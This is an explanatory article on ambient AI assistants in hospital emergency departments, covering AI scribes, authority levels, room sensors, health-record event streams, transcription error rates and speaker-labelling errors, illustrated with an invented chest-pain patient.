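# Ambient AI assistants that watch and act on human activity, and their use in hospital emergency departments

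## What is an ambient AI assistant, and what does it do in an emergency department?

An ambient AI assistant is an AI system that observes what people say and do, continuously or throughout one encounter, and responds without a separate request each time. It may write a note, give a warning, or take an action such as ordering a blood test. The most common kind in medicine is the AI scribe, which records the conversation between a clinician and a patient and drafts the clinical note from it. Emergency departments already use AI scribes, and some are testing assistants that do more than write notes.

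An ambient assistant starts by itself and takes more of the situation into account than a fixed alarm does before it responds. A chatbot falls outside this definition because it produces nothing until someone notices a need and types a request. A fixed alarm also starts by itself, but it follows one rule. A heart monitor, for example, sounds when the pulse passes a number that staff have set, whether the patient is deteriorating or has just climbed back into bed. *From 911 to Hospital* (Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) separates AI from automation in much the same way: automation carries out a fixed procedure, while AI relies on patterns learned from data. The paper adds that some real systems mix the two.

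A fully ambient system must do more than predict. Lee (2026) argues in *Proactive Computing*, a survey of the field, that the hard part is deciding whether, when and how to step in after making a prediction. *Deep Personalization* (2026) presents a simple non-medical example of this decision, a desktop assistant called Coco. Coco takes in time-stamped screenshots of a person's computer and a running summary of what the person has been doing. It outputs an updated summary, a guess at the person's immediate goal, a short rationale, and a 0 or 1, where 1 means that Coco should offer help now.

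By that standard, an AI scribe is a limited ambient assistant. The clinician often starts the recording by hand, and the output is always a draft note, so the software has few decisions to make about when to act. It counts as ambient because it processes a whole conversation that isn't addressed to it. As *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department* explains, speech recognition first turns the recording into text, and language software then turns the text into a draft for the clinician to check. In current products, the language software is usually a large language model (LLM), which is trained on large amounts of text and can interpret and generate language.

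### Five levels of authority

Before almost anything else, a hospital needs to know what an assistant is allowed to do once it has observed something. The possibilities fall into five levels of authority.

- *Record.* The assistant stores what it observes or infers, and staff do not act on it. A model in a silent trial has this much authority, since it runs on live data while its outputs stay hidden from those giving care. In *Reimagining the future of paediatric care through AI*, SickKids, Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children, describes such a trial of models that identify which scans and laboratory tests a child needs before a doctor has seen the child.
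- *Draft.* The assistant writes text that a clinician must review before anyone relies on it. Preiksaitis, Alvarez and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden*, studied Microsoft's DAX Copilot in Stanford's emergency department. The physician records the conversation with a phone app, and within minutes of the end draft text appears under four headings: history, examination, results, and assessment and plan.
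- *Warn.* The assistant sends a message that nobody asked for. One SickKids model alerts the psychiatric team automatically when the information from a child's first assessment points to a mental health crisis, according to Canadian Healthcare Technology's *SickKids gets ready to deploy their new AI apps developed in-house* (2025).
- *Prepare an action.* The assistant sets up an order, a referral or a prescription, and a clinician approves it or throws it away. The scribe made by the company Abridge comes close to this at more than 75 US veterans' medical centres, where, TechTarget's *VA deploys Abridge's AI scribing tool amid EHR modernization* reports, it recommends orders as well as drafting notes. That deployment covers primary care and 12 specialties, so it tells little about emergency work in particular.
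- *Act.* The assistant carries out the step without approval. Singh, Nagaraj and colleagues (2022), in *Assessment of Machine Learning–Based Medical Directives to Expedite Care*, asked whether models could order tests by themselves for children arriving at an emergency department. They analysed 77,219 visits and estimated that the best models might streamline care in 22.3% of them. This was a modelling exercise, and the software ordered nothing for a real child.

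Some systems fall between levels. The SickKids psychiatric alert sends a team, which is close to acting, but the team still decides what to do on arrival. Abridge's chief executive, Shiv Rao, claims in *The doctor's AI will see you now*, from The Infinite Loop by Nebius, that "we can hear your orders, so we can place your prescriptions". His claim leaves open whether a clinician signs each order before it goes out, which determines whether the system is preparing or acting. Approving a goal can also let a system take steps that the physician hasn't individually approved. *Proactive Agent Research Environment* (2026) describes a research assistant that has read-only access while it observes, and must propose a task and wait for approval before acting. It then works alone and sends no further message until it has finished or failed.

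A product can move up a level without anyone buying new software. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* cautions that, because an LLM accepts instructions in ordinary language, a user may unintentionally get a scribe to produce prompts for action that lie outside its intended purpose. The move also matters legally. *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a letter from NHS England and the UK's medicines and devices regulator, separates some products that only transcribe, summarise, draft letters or suggest codes from those meant to support diagnosis, treatment or automated clinical action, which count as medical devices. Both bodies expect the technology to develop towards ordering medicines and tests.

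### The scribes now in use

Most of the products hospitals have today are at the draft level, and they differ mainly in how they connect to the electronic health record (EHR), the hospital's software record of a patient's notes, results, orders and medicines. *Beyond human ears* distinguishes scribes built into the EHR from stand-alone scribes, which require the clinician to move the text into the EHR by hand. Some scribes process speech during the conversation and others afterwards. DAX Copilot at Stanford comes from an outside supplier but runs inside the EHR. Some EHR companies now make their own scribes. PYMNTS's *Doctors Stop Typing as AI Takes Over the Chart* reports that 50 physicians at a Brooklyn hospital, some of them in the emergency department, are piloting one from the hospital's EHR supplier. At least one scribe, Berta, is open source. Vaid, Weldon and colleagues (2026), several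 of whom work in emergency medicine in Alberta, describe it in *Berta, an Open-Source, Modular AI Scribe for Clinical Documentation*.

*AI-Powered Ambient Scribe Technology Experiences Among Emergency Physicians* estimates that documentation and other administrative tasks take up more than 40% of a shift, which gives emergency physicians a reason to want such a tool.

Hospitals have adopted ambient scribes quickly. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) estimates from a survey of 2,203 hospitals that 73% of US hospitals used ambient documentation in 2025. New Zealand has rolled out a scribe nationally. However, the US figure is for whole hospitals, and a hospital can have a scribe that its emergency physicians seldom use. At Stanford, where physicians chose whether to use the scribe for each patient, Preiksaitis and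 colleagues found that it was used in 18.2% of the 10,344 emergency visits they studied between February 2025 and March 2026.

### One patient with chest pain

Ruth, an invented patient, is 67 and has had tightness in her chest since lunch. An ambulance brings her to the emergency department at five in the afternoon. Chest pain is common (it was the main complaint in about 6% of the Stanford visits), and its causes range from a strained muscle to a heart attack.

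A nurse sees Ruth first for triage, the quick sorting of arrivals by urgency, using whatever information the nurse can gather in a few minutes. *Machine learning to predict hospital admission at triage in paediatric emergency care* lists the Emergency Severity Index (ESI) among the common triage tools. It has five levels, from 1 (most urgent) to 5 (least urgent), and Ruth gets a 2. An assistant could already help at this stage by using a microphone to pick up the ambulance crew's spoken report and Ruth's own answers, including a remark that another hospital put her on a blood thinner last year. A model like those at SickKids could prepare orders for a heart tracing and a blood test for troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases, so that the results are ready when the physician arrives. SickKids forecasts that its own models will save children two to three hours on average.

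An assistant with access to Ruth's EHR could then put her heart tracing from four years ago beside the new one. The EHR doesn't list her blood thinner, because the other hospital's record system does not connect with this one. Hou and colleagues list incompatible record systems among the problems with handovers from ambulance to hospital.

The physician examines Ruth at twenty to six with a scribe running. Most patients like her are seen without one. Based on counts reported by Preiksaitis and colleagues, scribes were used in about 11% of level 2 visits and 10% of visits to beds in the main department, compared with 40% of video visits. None of the eight level 1 patients in their data had a scribe.

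Ruth then waits a few hours for a repeat troponin test. An assistant that watches the room might help during this time, when nobody is at the bedside for long. *Trustworthy intelligent rooms* proposes equipping hospital rooms with cameras, depth sensors and thermal imaging to do this. *Technology Integration to Support Nurses in an "Inpatient Room of the Future"* suggests, among other ideas, alarms that fall silent once the nurse is at the bedside. Both are plans for hospital rooms in general. Wearable monitors are further along in emergency care. A review by Sossong, Kalaydjian and colleagues (2026), *Emergency Department-Centered Digital Health Transformation*, cites a study in which a wearable device detected deterioration an average of 39 minutes earlier than standard monitoring. The emergency evidence the review found on these monitors covers only feasibility, validation and prediction,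 and does not show that patients fare better.

When the shift changes at seven, the departing physician hands over to the next one, explaining who each patient is, what has happened and which results are still to come. The physician could easily forget to mention Ruth's second troponin. An assistant could draft a handover summary from the EHR and the recordings. Richwine and colleagues estimate that a third of US hospitals used AI to summarise charts for nurses' handovers in 2025. The Stanford study excluded every visit with a handover between physicians, so its findings do not cover a visit like Ruth's.

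The second troponin comes back normal, and the new physician, who now suspects a strained muscle, starts to prescribe ibuprofen. Taking ibuprofen with a blood thinner raises the risk of serious bleeding. The EHR has a fixed rule for that combination, but the rule relies on the medicine list, which is wrong. An assistant with access to the triage recording could connect the ibuprofen order to the blood thinner and warn the physician. This would be clinical decision support, which is software that gives clinicians patient-specific warnings or recommendations. AI Consult, used in Kenya's primary care clinics, is an existing tool of the same general type. With a little more authority, the assistant could also prepare a safer prescription and a follow-up appointment for the physician to approve, and draft the instructions that Ruth takes home at nine.

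### Why the emergency department is harder than a clinic room

A clinic visit usually involves one clinician and one patient with a known history, behind a closed door. Emergency physicians care for several patients at once and are often interrupted. *Failure to demonstrate effects of interruptions on diagnostic reasoning* cites averages of 9.7 interruptions an hour for emergency physicians and 3.9 for primary care physicians. The rate varies considerably between departments, and *Emergency department physicians' distribution of time in the fast paced-workflow* measured only 4.0 an hour. According to *Teaching and evaluating multitasking ability in emergency medicine residents*, interruptions become more frequent as a physician manages more patients at the same time. It is unclear whether they lead to wrong diagnoses; the three experiments in *Failure to demonstrate effects* did not find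 that they do. They cause a more direct problem for a scribe, because if a nurse interrupts one patient's visit to ask about another, the recording contains facts about both.

Sound is a problem even without interruptions. *A Conceptual Model for Ambient AI Adoption* (Biro, Pines and colleagues, 2026) links transcription errors to background noise, varied accents and several people speaking, and an emergency department has all three. One of the article's co-authors is from Suki, a scribe company, which gives the admission some extra weight. About one in five patients in the Stanford study needed an interpreter, so an answer may be spoken twice, by the patient in one language and by the interpreter in another.

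Some patients cannot give their own medical history because they are unconscious, confused, in too much pain to talk, or too young. A relative or an ambulance crew may supply parts of it, but sometimes nobody can. A tool that works from conversation has the least information about these patients, who are often the sickest. Research on these tools is also limited here, since Preiksaitis and colleagues excluded the resuscitation area, where staff treat people in immediate danger. They left it out because its work and record-keeping differ so much from those in the rest of the department.

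Emergency physicians also have to make decisions within minutes. Studies reviewed by Hou and colleagues found that people rely more on an AI suggestion when they have had little time to look at the situation before seeing it, and judge the suggestion better when they have enough time afterwards. A physician with a level 2 patient and six others waiting may not have enough time before or after the suggestion.

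## How does an assistant watch screens, records and rooms?

An ambient assistant repeats the same steps whether it is watching a laptop, a health record or a resuscitation room. It captures a signal, detects an event, interprets it in context, and updates its memory of the person. It then passes a possible response to the part of the software that decides whether to use it. Engineers often merge two of these steps, and many research systems stop after detection.

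### The observation loop

A warning about combining ibuprofen with Ruth's blood thinner depends on a remark she made at triage, and it reaches the physician only if every step works.

The triage microphone has to capture Ruth's remark about the medicine, because later steps can't use anything that no sensor picked up. If she mentions it only in a corridor without a microphone, better software won't recover it. Recording can also change what people do. *Who Is in the Room?* (De Masi, Manzano and colleagues, 2026), a position paper on recording children's emergencies, cites a study that counted 3.75 hand-hygiene events an hour when clinicians were observed and 1.48 when they were not. The observers in that study were people, and the paper also cites a meta-analysis in which cameras changed behaviour less often than human observers did. Still, any model trained on recordings may learn how staff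 behave when they know they are on camera.

The software then has to detect the name of a medicine in several minutes of talk about other things. (The next section covers the separate problem of turning speech into text.) A detector can miss an event or report one that never happened, and when it watches constantly, even a low rate of false reports gives staff many to deal with. A camera system that makes one judgement a second makes 28,800 in an eight-hour shift. If one in a thousand is a false report, staff get about 29 per room per shift.

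Detecting a medicine's name doesn't establish who takes it. Ruth might be talking about her husband's medicine, or about one she stopped taking in March. Actions are ambiguous too. A trauma team that puts a line into a patient's vein may want to draw blood or give a drug. In *Human intention recognition for trauma resuscitation*, Li, Kim and colleagues developed a model to infer which goal a team is pursuing, so that software can detect when the team isn't pursuing a goal the patient needs.

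The assistant has to keep the fact until it matters, which in Ruth's case is hours later. A useful memory entry holds the fact, its source, its time and an estimate of its reliability. Entries go out of date, and they can be linked to the wrong person. If the software files its observations by bed number and Ruth moves to another bed, it will attribute her blood thinner to the next patient in her old bed. Mistakes can also persist from one update to the next. Coco, the desktop assistant described earlier, builds each new summary on the last, so a wrong guess in one summary becomes part of the evidence for the next.

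When the ibuprofen order appears in the EHR, the software can connect it with the stored remark and produce a candidate response, perhaps a one-line warning that quotes what Ruth said at triage. An accurate response may still be useless if it comes after she has swallowed the tablet or omits the source the physician needs to check it. Whether to show the response is a separate decision that requires its own evidence.

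Errors accumulate across the five steps. If each step works 95% of the time and failures are independent, the whole chain works about 77% of the time (0.95 to the fifth power). Real failures are seldom independent, since a noisy room makes both detection and interpretation worse, so the true figure could be higher or lower. Either way, the accuracy of a single step, which is what most studies report, can't be used as the accuracy of the warning.

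### Computer screens and headset cameras

Software can follow someone's work on a computer through screenshots or app events. A screenshot shows whatever the person sees, in any program, and a vision-language model (one that accepts images as well as text) can describe it. But a screenshot also captures any private message that is open, and it misses whatever has scrolled out of view. App events are short reports from a program, such as "file opened" or "order signed". They are exact and take little computing power to process, but the assistant gets only the events the program's makers chose to expose.

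Coco, from *Deep Personalization*, has to infer needs that aren't stated on the screen. The writer of a half-finished email may be stuck on the wording, looking up a fact, or at lunch. Only what came before can distinguish these cases, so Coco keeps a running summary. The same design would be harder to use in an emergency department, where a physician may open four patients' charts in five minutes and a summary that runs across all four could easily attribute one patient's problem to another.

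Keeping a long history of screens creates a security problem even when the history never leaves the computer. Microsoft announced Recall in May 2024 for a new class of Windows laptops. It saves a snapshot of the screen every few seconds, extracts the text, and stores both on the machine so that the owner can search them later. Security researchers found that the preview version kept the text in an ordinary database, which other software running under the owner's account could read. A thief or malware could therefore have copied a searchable record of what the owner had looked at.

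Microsoft postponed Recall's release and changed its design. Recall is now off until the user turns it on, and it requires a face, fingerprint or PIN check to open. Microsoft also encrypts the snapshots, ties the keys to a security chip, processes the data in an isolated part of the computer's memory, and filters out some sensitive content such as passwords and card numbers. The wider release began in April 2025. These protections suit a laptop with one owner, but emergency staff share workstations and leave them in a hurry. A hospital that wanted a screen history would have to decide whose history it is, and every snapshot could contain a patient's chart.

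A headset camera lets an assistant keep watching when the wearer leaves the desk. *Sensible Agent* (Du and Lee, 2025) describes a Google research prototype with four components, built for augmented-reality headsets, which overlay text and images on the wearer's view.

The context parser uses a vision-language model to describe the current camera frame, including the wearer's activity and location, and a separate sound classifier to measure how noisy the place is. The proactive query generator, a language model whose prompt contains six worked examples from an earlier data-collection study, then chooses what to offer. Its output specifies an action (such as recommending a dish), the form of the question (yes or no, several options, or just an icon), and whether to use sound, vision or both. The interaction module presents the suggestion and turns on the reply methods that suit the situation,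 so that a wearer with busy hands can nod and one in a loud room needn't speak. Once the wearer has chosen, the response generator writes an answer and reads it aloud. The prototype has little memory, and Du and Lee list a longer-term history of the user as future work.

Google tested the Sensible Agent prototype on ten people. Each went through 12 everyday scenarios, such as reading a menu or cooking, in immersive video or on a staged set, and used both Sensible Agent and a conventional assistant that waits for a spoken command. On a 100-point scale of mental demand, Sensible Agent averaged 21.1 and the conventional assistant 65.0. Participants also preferred Sensible Agent, rating it 6.0 against 3.8 on a seven-point scale, though scores for overall usability did not differ significantly. Interactions with Sensible Agent took longer, averaging 28.5 seconds against 16.4, which Du and Lee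 attribute to the extra step of proposing something and waiting for the user to agree.

A test with ten people in scenarios that the developers chose can show that the interface is pleasant to use, but not how often its suggestions would be wrong on an ordinary day. For emergency work, the reply by nod or glance looks like the more useful part, since clinicians often have gloves on and both hands occupied, but the twelve extra seconds would be harder to accept there than in a museum.

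### The health record as a stream of events

The EHR is the easiest thing in a hospital for software to watch, because it already divides the work into events. When a clerk registers Ruth, a nurse enters her triage level, or the laboratory finishes her troponin test, the program involved sends a short message to the other systems that use the information. The message contains a patient identifier, a time, the type of event and the content. Hospitals commonly use a family of standards called HL7 for these messages, so that a laboratory system from one company can exchange data with an EHR from another. An assistant can subscribe to the messages or check the EHR for changes at regular intervals. It can then respond to each type of event differently, for example by recalculating a patient's risk after a new troponin result or checking a new prescription against the medicine list.

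Before other software can use the important facts in typed notes, a language model has to extract them from free text that may be abbreviated or misspelled. The review *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine* describes a model that reads triage notes as they arrive and predicts which patients will need admission to hospital. Its negative predictive value was 89%, which means that about one in nine of the patients it marked as unlikely to be admitted was admitted anyway. That may be accurate enough for planning beds, but it would be a poor basis for sending someone home.

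King, Farrington and colleagues (2022), in *Machine learning for real-time aggregated prediction of hospital admission for emergency patients*, built a larger system of this kind on live records at a UK teaching hospital. They trained a set of models on 109,465 emergency visits, because the information available ten minutes after arrival differs from what is available after three hours. They measured accuracy by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who was admitted than to one who wasn't. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. The models scored between 0.82 and 0.90, depending on how long the patient had been in the department. The team then added up the individual probabilities to forecast how many beds the hospital would soon need, with a mean error of 4.0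 admissions. Some of the errors about individual patients cancel out in the total.

Software can also show each patient's risk as it changes. *Design and Implementation of a Comprehensive AI Dashboard for Real-Time Prediction* describes one department's screen, which lists current patients who have any of eight conditions and turns a bed number red when a model predicts a high risk. Ruth's bed would appear on the screen because chest pain is one of the eight conditions, with separate predictions for heart attack and death.

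The event stream lags behind care because it updates only when staff enter data, which they do afterwards. If a nurse gives a drug at 6:10 and enters it at 6:40, the software is half an hour behind. The stream also leaves out anything that nobody enters, which is how Ruth's blood thinner went missing. The gap is probably widest in resuscitation, where staff have to act first and record it later. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) use this to argue for cameras in *Focusing on What Matters*. They say decision support for trauma teams has been impractical during live care because a team member has to enter the data by hand.

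### Cameras and other sensors in the room

Hospitals and researchers have tried several kinds of room sensor, which differ in what they detect and how much they reveal about people. *Human-Centered Ambient and Wearable Sensing for Automated Monitoring in Dementia Care* (Kadem, Masri and colleagues, 2025), a review of 48 studies from homes and care institutions, describes most of them.

| Sensor | What it can pick up | Main limits |
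|---|---|---|
| Colour camera | Posture, hands, tools; pulse, from slight changes in skin colour | People block its view, and it records faces |
| Depth camera | The distance to each surface, and so body shape and movement | Loses the surface detail that distinguishes small tasks |
| Lidar (pulsed laser light) | Position, movement and falls, without an identifiable picture | Produces a large amount of data to process |
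| Radar | Movement, breathing and heartbeat, in darkness and through clothing | Gives no readable picture of what a person is handling |
| Pressure mat | Whether someone is walking, sitting or lying down | Covers only the bed, chair or floor above it |
| Radio tag | Where a tagged person or tool is | Someone must tag every tool first |

Recognising an action from video takes more than recognising objects. Zhang, Li and colleagues used a ceiling camera in the resuscitation room of a US children's hospital. Their software finds each person in the picture and tries to keep track of each one as staff cross in front of one another. Once a second, it scores whether each person is doing one of five tasks: fitting a neck collar, placing a line in a vein, rolling the patient, covering the patient with a warm blanket, or taking a temperature. It follows people individually because a model that analyses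 the whole scene tends to miss a needle or thermometer, which fills much less than 5% of the picture. The tasks normally last more than 30 seconds, so the software also averages its scores over time to remove brief errors when someone blocks the view.

The team had recordings of 230 real trauma cases, averaging 25 minutes. It used 170 without labels to teach the model general visual patterns, and 40 with labels to train it on the tasks. On the remaining 20, the system reached a mean average precision of 0.78. This score runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the model ranks true instances of a task above false ones, so 0.78 doesn't mean the system was right 78% of the time. All the recordings came from the same room, so the result may not hold in a department with a different layout or camera angle.

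An assistant can recognise the phase of a resuscitation more easily than individual tasks, and from less revealing images. In *Real-time Medical Phase Recognition using Long-term Video Understanding and Progress Gate Method*, Zhang, Marsic and Burd (2021) used a depth camera on the side wall, to protect the privacy of patients and staff, and identified which of five phases a trauma resuscitation had reached. The system was trained on 150 cases and was 91% accurate on 33 test cases. Depth images did not carry enough detail to identify individual tasks, so this line of research went back to colour video for them. A hospital that wants to detect such details as whether a line is in therefore has to accept more intrusive images.

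Some tasks that look simple, such as counting staff, remain difficult. In *Activity Recognition from Newborn Resuscitation Videos* (2023), a system working from poor-quality recordings estimated the number of staff present correctly only 68.32% of the time. Sound alone seems to be a weak guide to what a team is doing. *State-of-the-art of situation recognition systems for intraoperative procedures* lists a microphone-only system that recognised the phases of trauma resuscitation with 41.13% accuracy, and another that combined sound with depth video and reached 80%. Both tests were small and the systems differed in other ways, but the gap makes sense because much of a resuscitation is done by hand, and a scribe picks up only what people say aloud.

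Analysing a recording afterwards is less demanding, since nobody is waiting for the answer. Trauma centres review videos of their work to improve it, but this takes staff many hours. *Enhanced Trauma Video Review With Computer Vision* (Villarreal, Heo and colleagues, 2025) applied computer vision to 95 de-identified trauma videos, with the aim of automating parts of the review.

#### Predicting admission from 30 seconds of video

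Experienced clinicians get an impression of how ill someone is before reading any numbers. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Cardio-respiratory deep learning model to predict hospital admission from emergency department electrocardiogram*, cite evidence that clinicians who watch a patient for about 30 seconds are right around 80% of the time about whether the patient will be admitted. Their own study tried to capture part of that impression. At triage in a Taiwanese university hospital, researchers used a phone on a stand to film 118 adults for 30 seconds each. The videos showed the masked lower face, neck and clothed chest. The software finds the face mask, assumes that the largest mask in view belongs to the patient, and measures the movement of the chest beneath it. It converts this movement into a breathing curve, which it combines with the patient's heart tracing, if there is one,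 to predict admission.

The combined model had an AUROC of 0.863. A simpler model that used triage level, age, sex, heart rate and breathing rate scored 0.730 on the same patients. The combined model's overall accuracy was 81%, but a model that predicted "not admitted" for everyone would have been right 73% of the time, because only 32 of the 118 patients were admitted. In 20 patients enrolled later at the same hospital, the AUROC was 0.780, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.562 to 0.970, so the model could be anything from nearly useless to excellent.

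Triage nurses sent 33 of the 118 patients for a heart tracing because their symptoms looked serious. Among those 33, the combined model's AUROC was only 0.600, not far above chance. The model's performance across the whole group may come partly from the nurses' judgment, because one of its inputs is whether a patient had a tracing. Of the 33 patients with a tracing, 18 were admitted, compared with 14 of the other 85, so that input alone would give an AUROC of about 0.69. Breathing video alone had an AUROC of 0.810 across the whole group but only 0.585 among the 33. These numbers of patients are small, so the results could be too high or too low. Still, the evidence is weakest for patients like Ruth, who has chest pain and would certainly get a heart tracing.

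The study also excluded patients who needed immediate resuscitation, and none of those enrolled was at the most urgent triage level. An earlier study that Chen and colleagues use for comparison recorded the general appearance and behaviour of 723 patients. It combined video with clinical data and the patient's main complaint, and reached an AUROC of 0.714. King and colleagues got 0.82 to 0.90 from records the hospital already kept. These figures are hard to compare directly because the patients and hospitals differed, but a department considering filming at triage would want proof that video adds useful information to its existing records.

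#### Watching patients who are alone

Most research on room sensors comes from outside emergency care. Detecting falls is an obvious use, since falls often happen when nobody is looking. The systems Kadem and colleagues review include a lidar sensor that detects movement and falls in dementia care institutions. They describe its precision as high and note that it records no identifiable image. They also report radar that picks up breathing and heartbeat even when the person makes small movements. Yeung, Rinaldo and colleagues used computer vision to detect patients being helped to move, which is part of recovery in intensive care (*A computer vision system for deep learning-based detection of patient mobilization activities*, 2019).

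Monitoring is easier in these settings than in an emergency department. A care-home resident sleeps in the same room for months, so a system can learn what is normal for that person, whereas Ruth is in her bay for a few hours, with relatives and staff coming and going. A confused patient can't take off a wall sensor as they could a wearable, but the sensor has to tell apart the people who share the space.

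#### From watching to acting: ActOR

Most room sensors give information to people, but in *ActOR*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) use one to guide a humanoid robot that clears up after an operation. They tested the system in software simulations of two real operating rooms, then in a physical mock operating room. No patients or staff were present in any test.

ActOR makes the memory step unusually easy to see. A wall camera and a camera on the robot's head feed a shared model of the room that lists each object's name, position, size and state (free or in the robot's hand). The software removes an object from the model only after repeated depth readings show that its place is empty. An LLM uses this model to plan a series of actions, which the robot carries out in order. When an action fails or the plan runs out, the LLM receives the updated room model and a record of the results so far,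 then decides what to do next. Its instructions include a caution that any ambient assistant could use: an empty memory means that nobody has looked yet, and an object that can't be seen through an obstructed view may still be there.

In the simulated rooms, the wall camera cut the robot's searches from 1.05 to 0.12 per trial when an object started outside the robot's own view. Success rose from 40 to 48 of 60 trials, though the confidence intervals overlap. Feedback made a larger difference. A version that stopped at the first reported failure succeeded in 28 of 60 trials, while the version that could retry or replan succeeded in 50. The researchers also tested stale memory by moving the target at least half a metre without updating the room model. The version with feedback recovered in 11 of 18 such trials, and the version without it recovered in 3.

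The physical robot put a bottle into a waste bin in 14 of 20 attempts in the mock room. Five of the six failures began when the vision model missed the bottle or misidentified it.

The researchers supplied some of the interpretation by stating in their instructions that bottles left out after a procedure are used and that the box of gloves isn't waste. A camera can't tell this from appearance alone. The lesson about feedback also applies only partly to an assistant. A robot can measure whether its gripper is holding a bottle and try again if it isn't, but an assistant that has misheard the name of Ruth's medicine gets no such signal unless a person corrects it.

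### Processing on the device or in the cloud

The assistant's computation can run on the device (the laptop, the headset, or a computer inside the hospital) or in the cloud, on a supplier's servers that the device reaches over the internet. The choice affects delay, privacy, and what happens when the connection fails.

Sending data to a cloud model and back takes time, especially for video, because the files are large. But a cloud model can be far larger than any that fits in a headset, so it may interpret a scene better, and a small local model on a slow device isn't always faster. Many systems therefore split the work. *ActOR* sends images to one cloud model when it needs to identify objects and uses another to plan. A single local computer controls the robot's movements and checks about once a second which spaces in the room are occupied. The same division would suit a hospital bay. A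 local model could detect immediately that a patient is climbing out of bed, while a cloud model takes several seconds to summarise the last hour.

Local processing has a clear privacy advantage because the raw recording need not leave the room. Kadem and colleagues describe camera systems that analyse everything on site and transmit no sensitive video, and others that keep only the features needed for care and discard the rest. *ActOR* lists its reliance on outside models as a privacy concern for clinical use and suggests models that a hospital could run itself, but adds that even strong vision models are still unreliable in cluttered scenes. Local storage also carries risk. Recall kept its data on the owner's machine, but the machine did not protect it well enough. Both local and outside processing raise the questions of where recordings go and who must agree to them.

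A lost connection stops a cloud assistant unless the device can store the signal and send it later. The delay does little harm to a draft note but makes a fall alarm useless. A local system keeps running when the internet fails, but it may still lose its link to the EHR, and then it would check Ruth's ibuprofen against an old medicine list. Staff also need to know when the assistant has stopped watching, because a screen without warnings could mean either that the patient is safe or that the network is down.

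## How does a recorded conversation become a clinical note?

An AI scribe produces a note in seven steps. A clinician starts a recording. Software then turns the speech into text, labels the speakers, selects what matters, drafts the note and places the draft in the right sections. The clinician then edits and signs it. As in the observation loop, a mistake at one step usually carries into the next.

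### Starting the recording

Stanford's emergency physicians record through Haiku, the phone app of the hospital's EHR. *Clinician Experiences With Ambient Scribe Technology to Assist With Documentation Burden* describes an outpatient pilot in which clinicians used the same scribe and app. They opened the patient's visit on the phone, got consent from the patient and anyone else present, and pressed a record button on that screen, so the recording belongs to whichever visit is open.

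The clinician stops the recording at the end of the visit. At Vanderbilt University Medical Center, which gave this scribe to its clinics and emergency department in January 2025, a transcript then goes to Microsoft's cloud and a draft note comes back within minutes (Wright, Nall and colleagues, 2025, *Enterprise-wide simultaneous deployment of ambient scribe technology*). Ruth's physician may be at another bedside by the time they can see what the software missed.

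### From speech to text

Speech-recognition software uses the recorded sounds and the surrounding words to estimate which words were most likely spoken. It transcribes common phrases more reliably than rare names. One study in the review *Assessing the Reliability, Accuracy, and Relevance of Artificial Intelligence Speech Recognition* found that commercial systems almost never transcribed the heart medicine metoprolol succinate correctly.

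The standard measure of a transcript is its word error rate:

word error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) ÷ words actually spoken

Suppose Ruth says "I have no pain in my arm or my jaw", which is ten words. One system transcribes this as "Have no pain in the arm or, um, my jaw." It has deleted "I", substituted "the" for "my" and inserted "um", so its word error rate is (1 + 1 + 1) ÷ 10, or 30%. Another system transcribes it as "I have pain in my arm or my jaw." It has only deleted "no", so its rate is 10%. The second transcript is the dangerous one despite its lower error rate, because it reports pain that Ruth denied, and chest pain that spreads to the arm or jaw is a warning sign of a heart attack.

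Real systems can also make fewer errors overall but more that matter to patient care. *A Controlled Single-Speaker Evaluation of Ambient Voice Technologies' Speech-to-Text Function* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026) tested eight systems on recordings of one person reading 100 surgical case reports aloud. Heidi, an AI scribe, made 1,528 errors, while Whisper, a speech-recognition model from OpenAI, made 3,337. But Heidi made slightly more errors that could have affected a patient's care, 89 compared with Whisper's 77.

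An average error rate can also hide whose words the software got wrong. *Accuracy of large language model transcription of simulated physician-patient verbal interactions* (Nolan and Burke, 2026) tested Google's NotebookLM on 12 practice consultations between medical students and people trained to play a patient. The word error rate was about 3.7%, which is better than the benchmark of about 6% for professional human transcribers given in *For the record*, a review of ambient scribes (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026). Even so, each consultation of about 14 minutes contained an average of 19 errors that changed the meaning of a word or phrase. The software also lost or replaced 7.2% of the patients' words but only 1.9% of the students', although a medical history depends mostly on what the patient says.

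Transcription software has particular trouble with short answers. In tests, Google's and Amazon's systems deleted or distorted sounds such as "mm-hm" and "uh-uh" more than 90% of the time. If the physician asks whether Ruth takes a blood thinner and she answers "mm-hm", the transcript may include the question but not her answer.

An LLM can correct some of these errors by checking whether the text makes sense. When O'Kane and colleagues gave GPT-5 the output of one speech-recognition system, it resolved 51 of 89 clinically significant errors. For example, it changed "flucocytosine", a non-existent drug, to flucloxacillin, an antibiotic that suited the infection in the case report. But it left "6%" where the speaker had said "60%", presumably because both were plausible. It also introduced four new significant errors, including changing "malformation" to "malignant". This method works best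 on errors that make no sense in context, which a physician would probably have noticed anyway.

### Who said what

A transcript can have every word right without showing who said what. Speaker-labelling software typically compares the sound of the voices, groups the stretches of speech that seem to come from the same person, and gives each group a label such as "physician" or "patient". If Ruth's son mentions his own penicillin allergy and the software assigns the sentence to her, the note may list an allergy she doesn't have, even with a word error rate of zero.

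Nolan and Burke found mistakes in speaker labelling even with two speakers in a quiet exam room. In an average consultation, the speaker changed 206 times. NotebookLM made 15 mistakes about where these changes occurred and attributed 48 words to the wrong person. About five of the 15 mistakes altered the meaning. The speakers talked over each other 17 times per consultation, and those moments accounted for about a fifth of all word errors.

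A product that transcribes words more accurately may be worse at identifying who said them. In a small pilot on two of the recordings, AssemblyAI attributed 1.4% of words to the wrong speaker, compared with 3.6% for NotebookLM, but its word error rate was 10.4%, compared with NotebookLM's 4.0%. A hospital that compares scribes on word error rate alone could therefore buy the one that more often confuses a patient with a relative.

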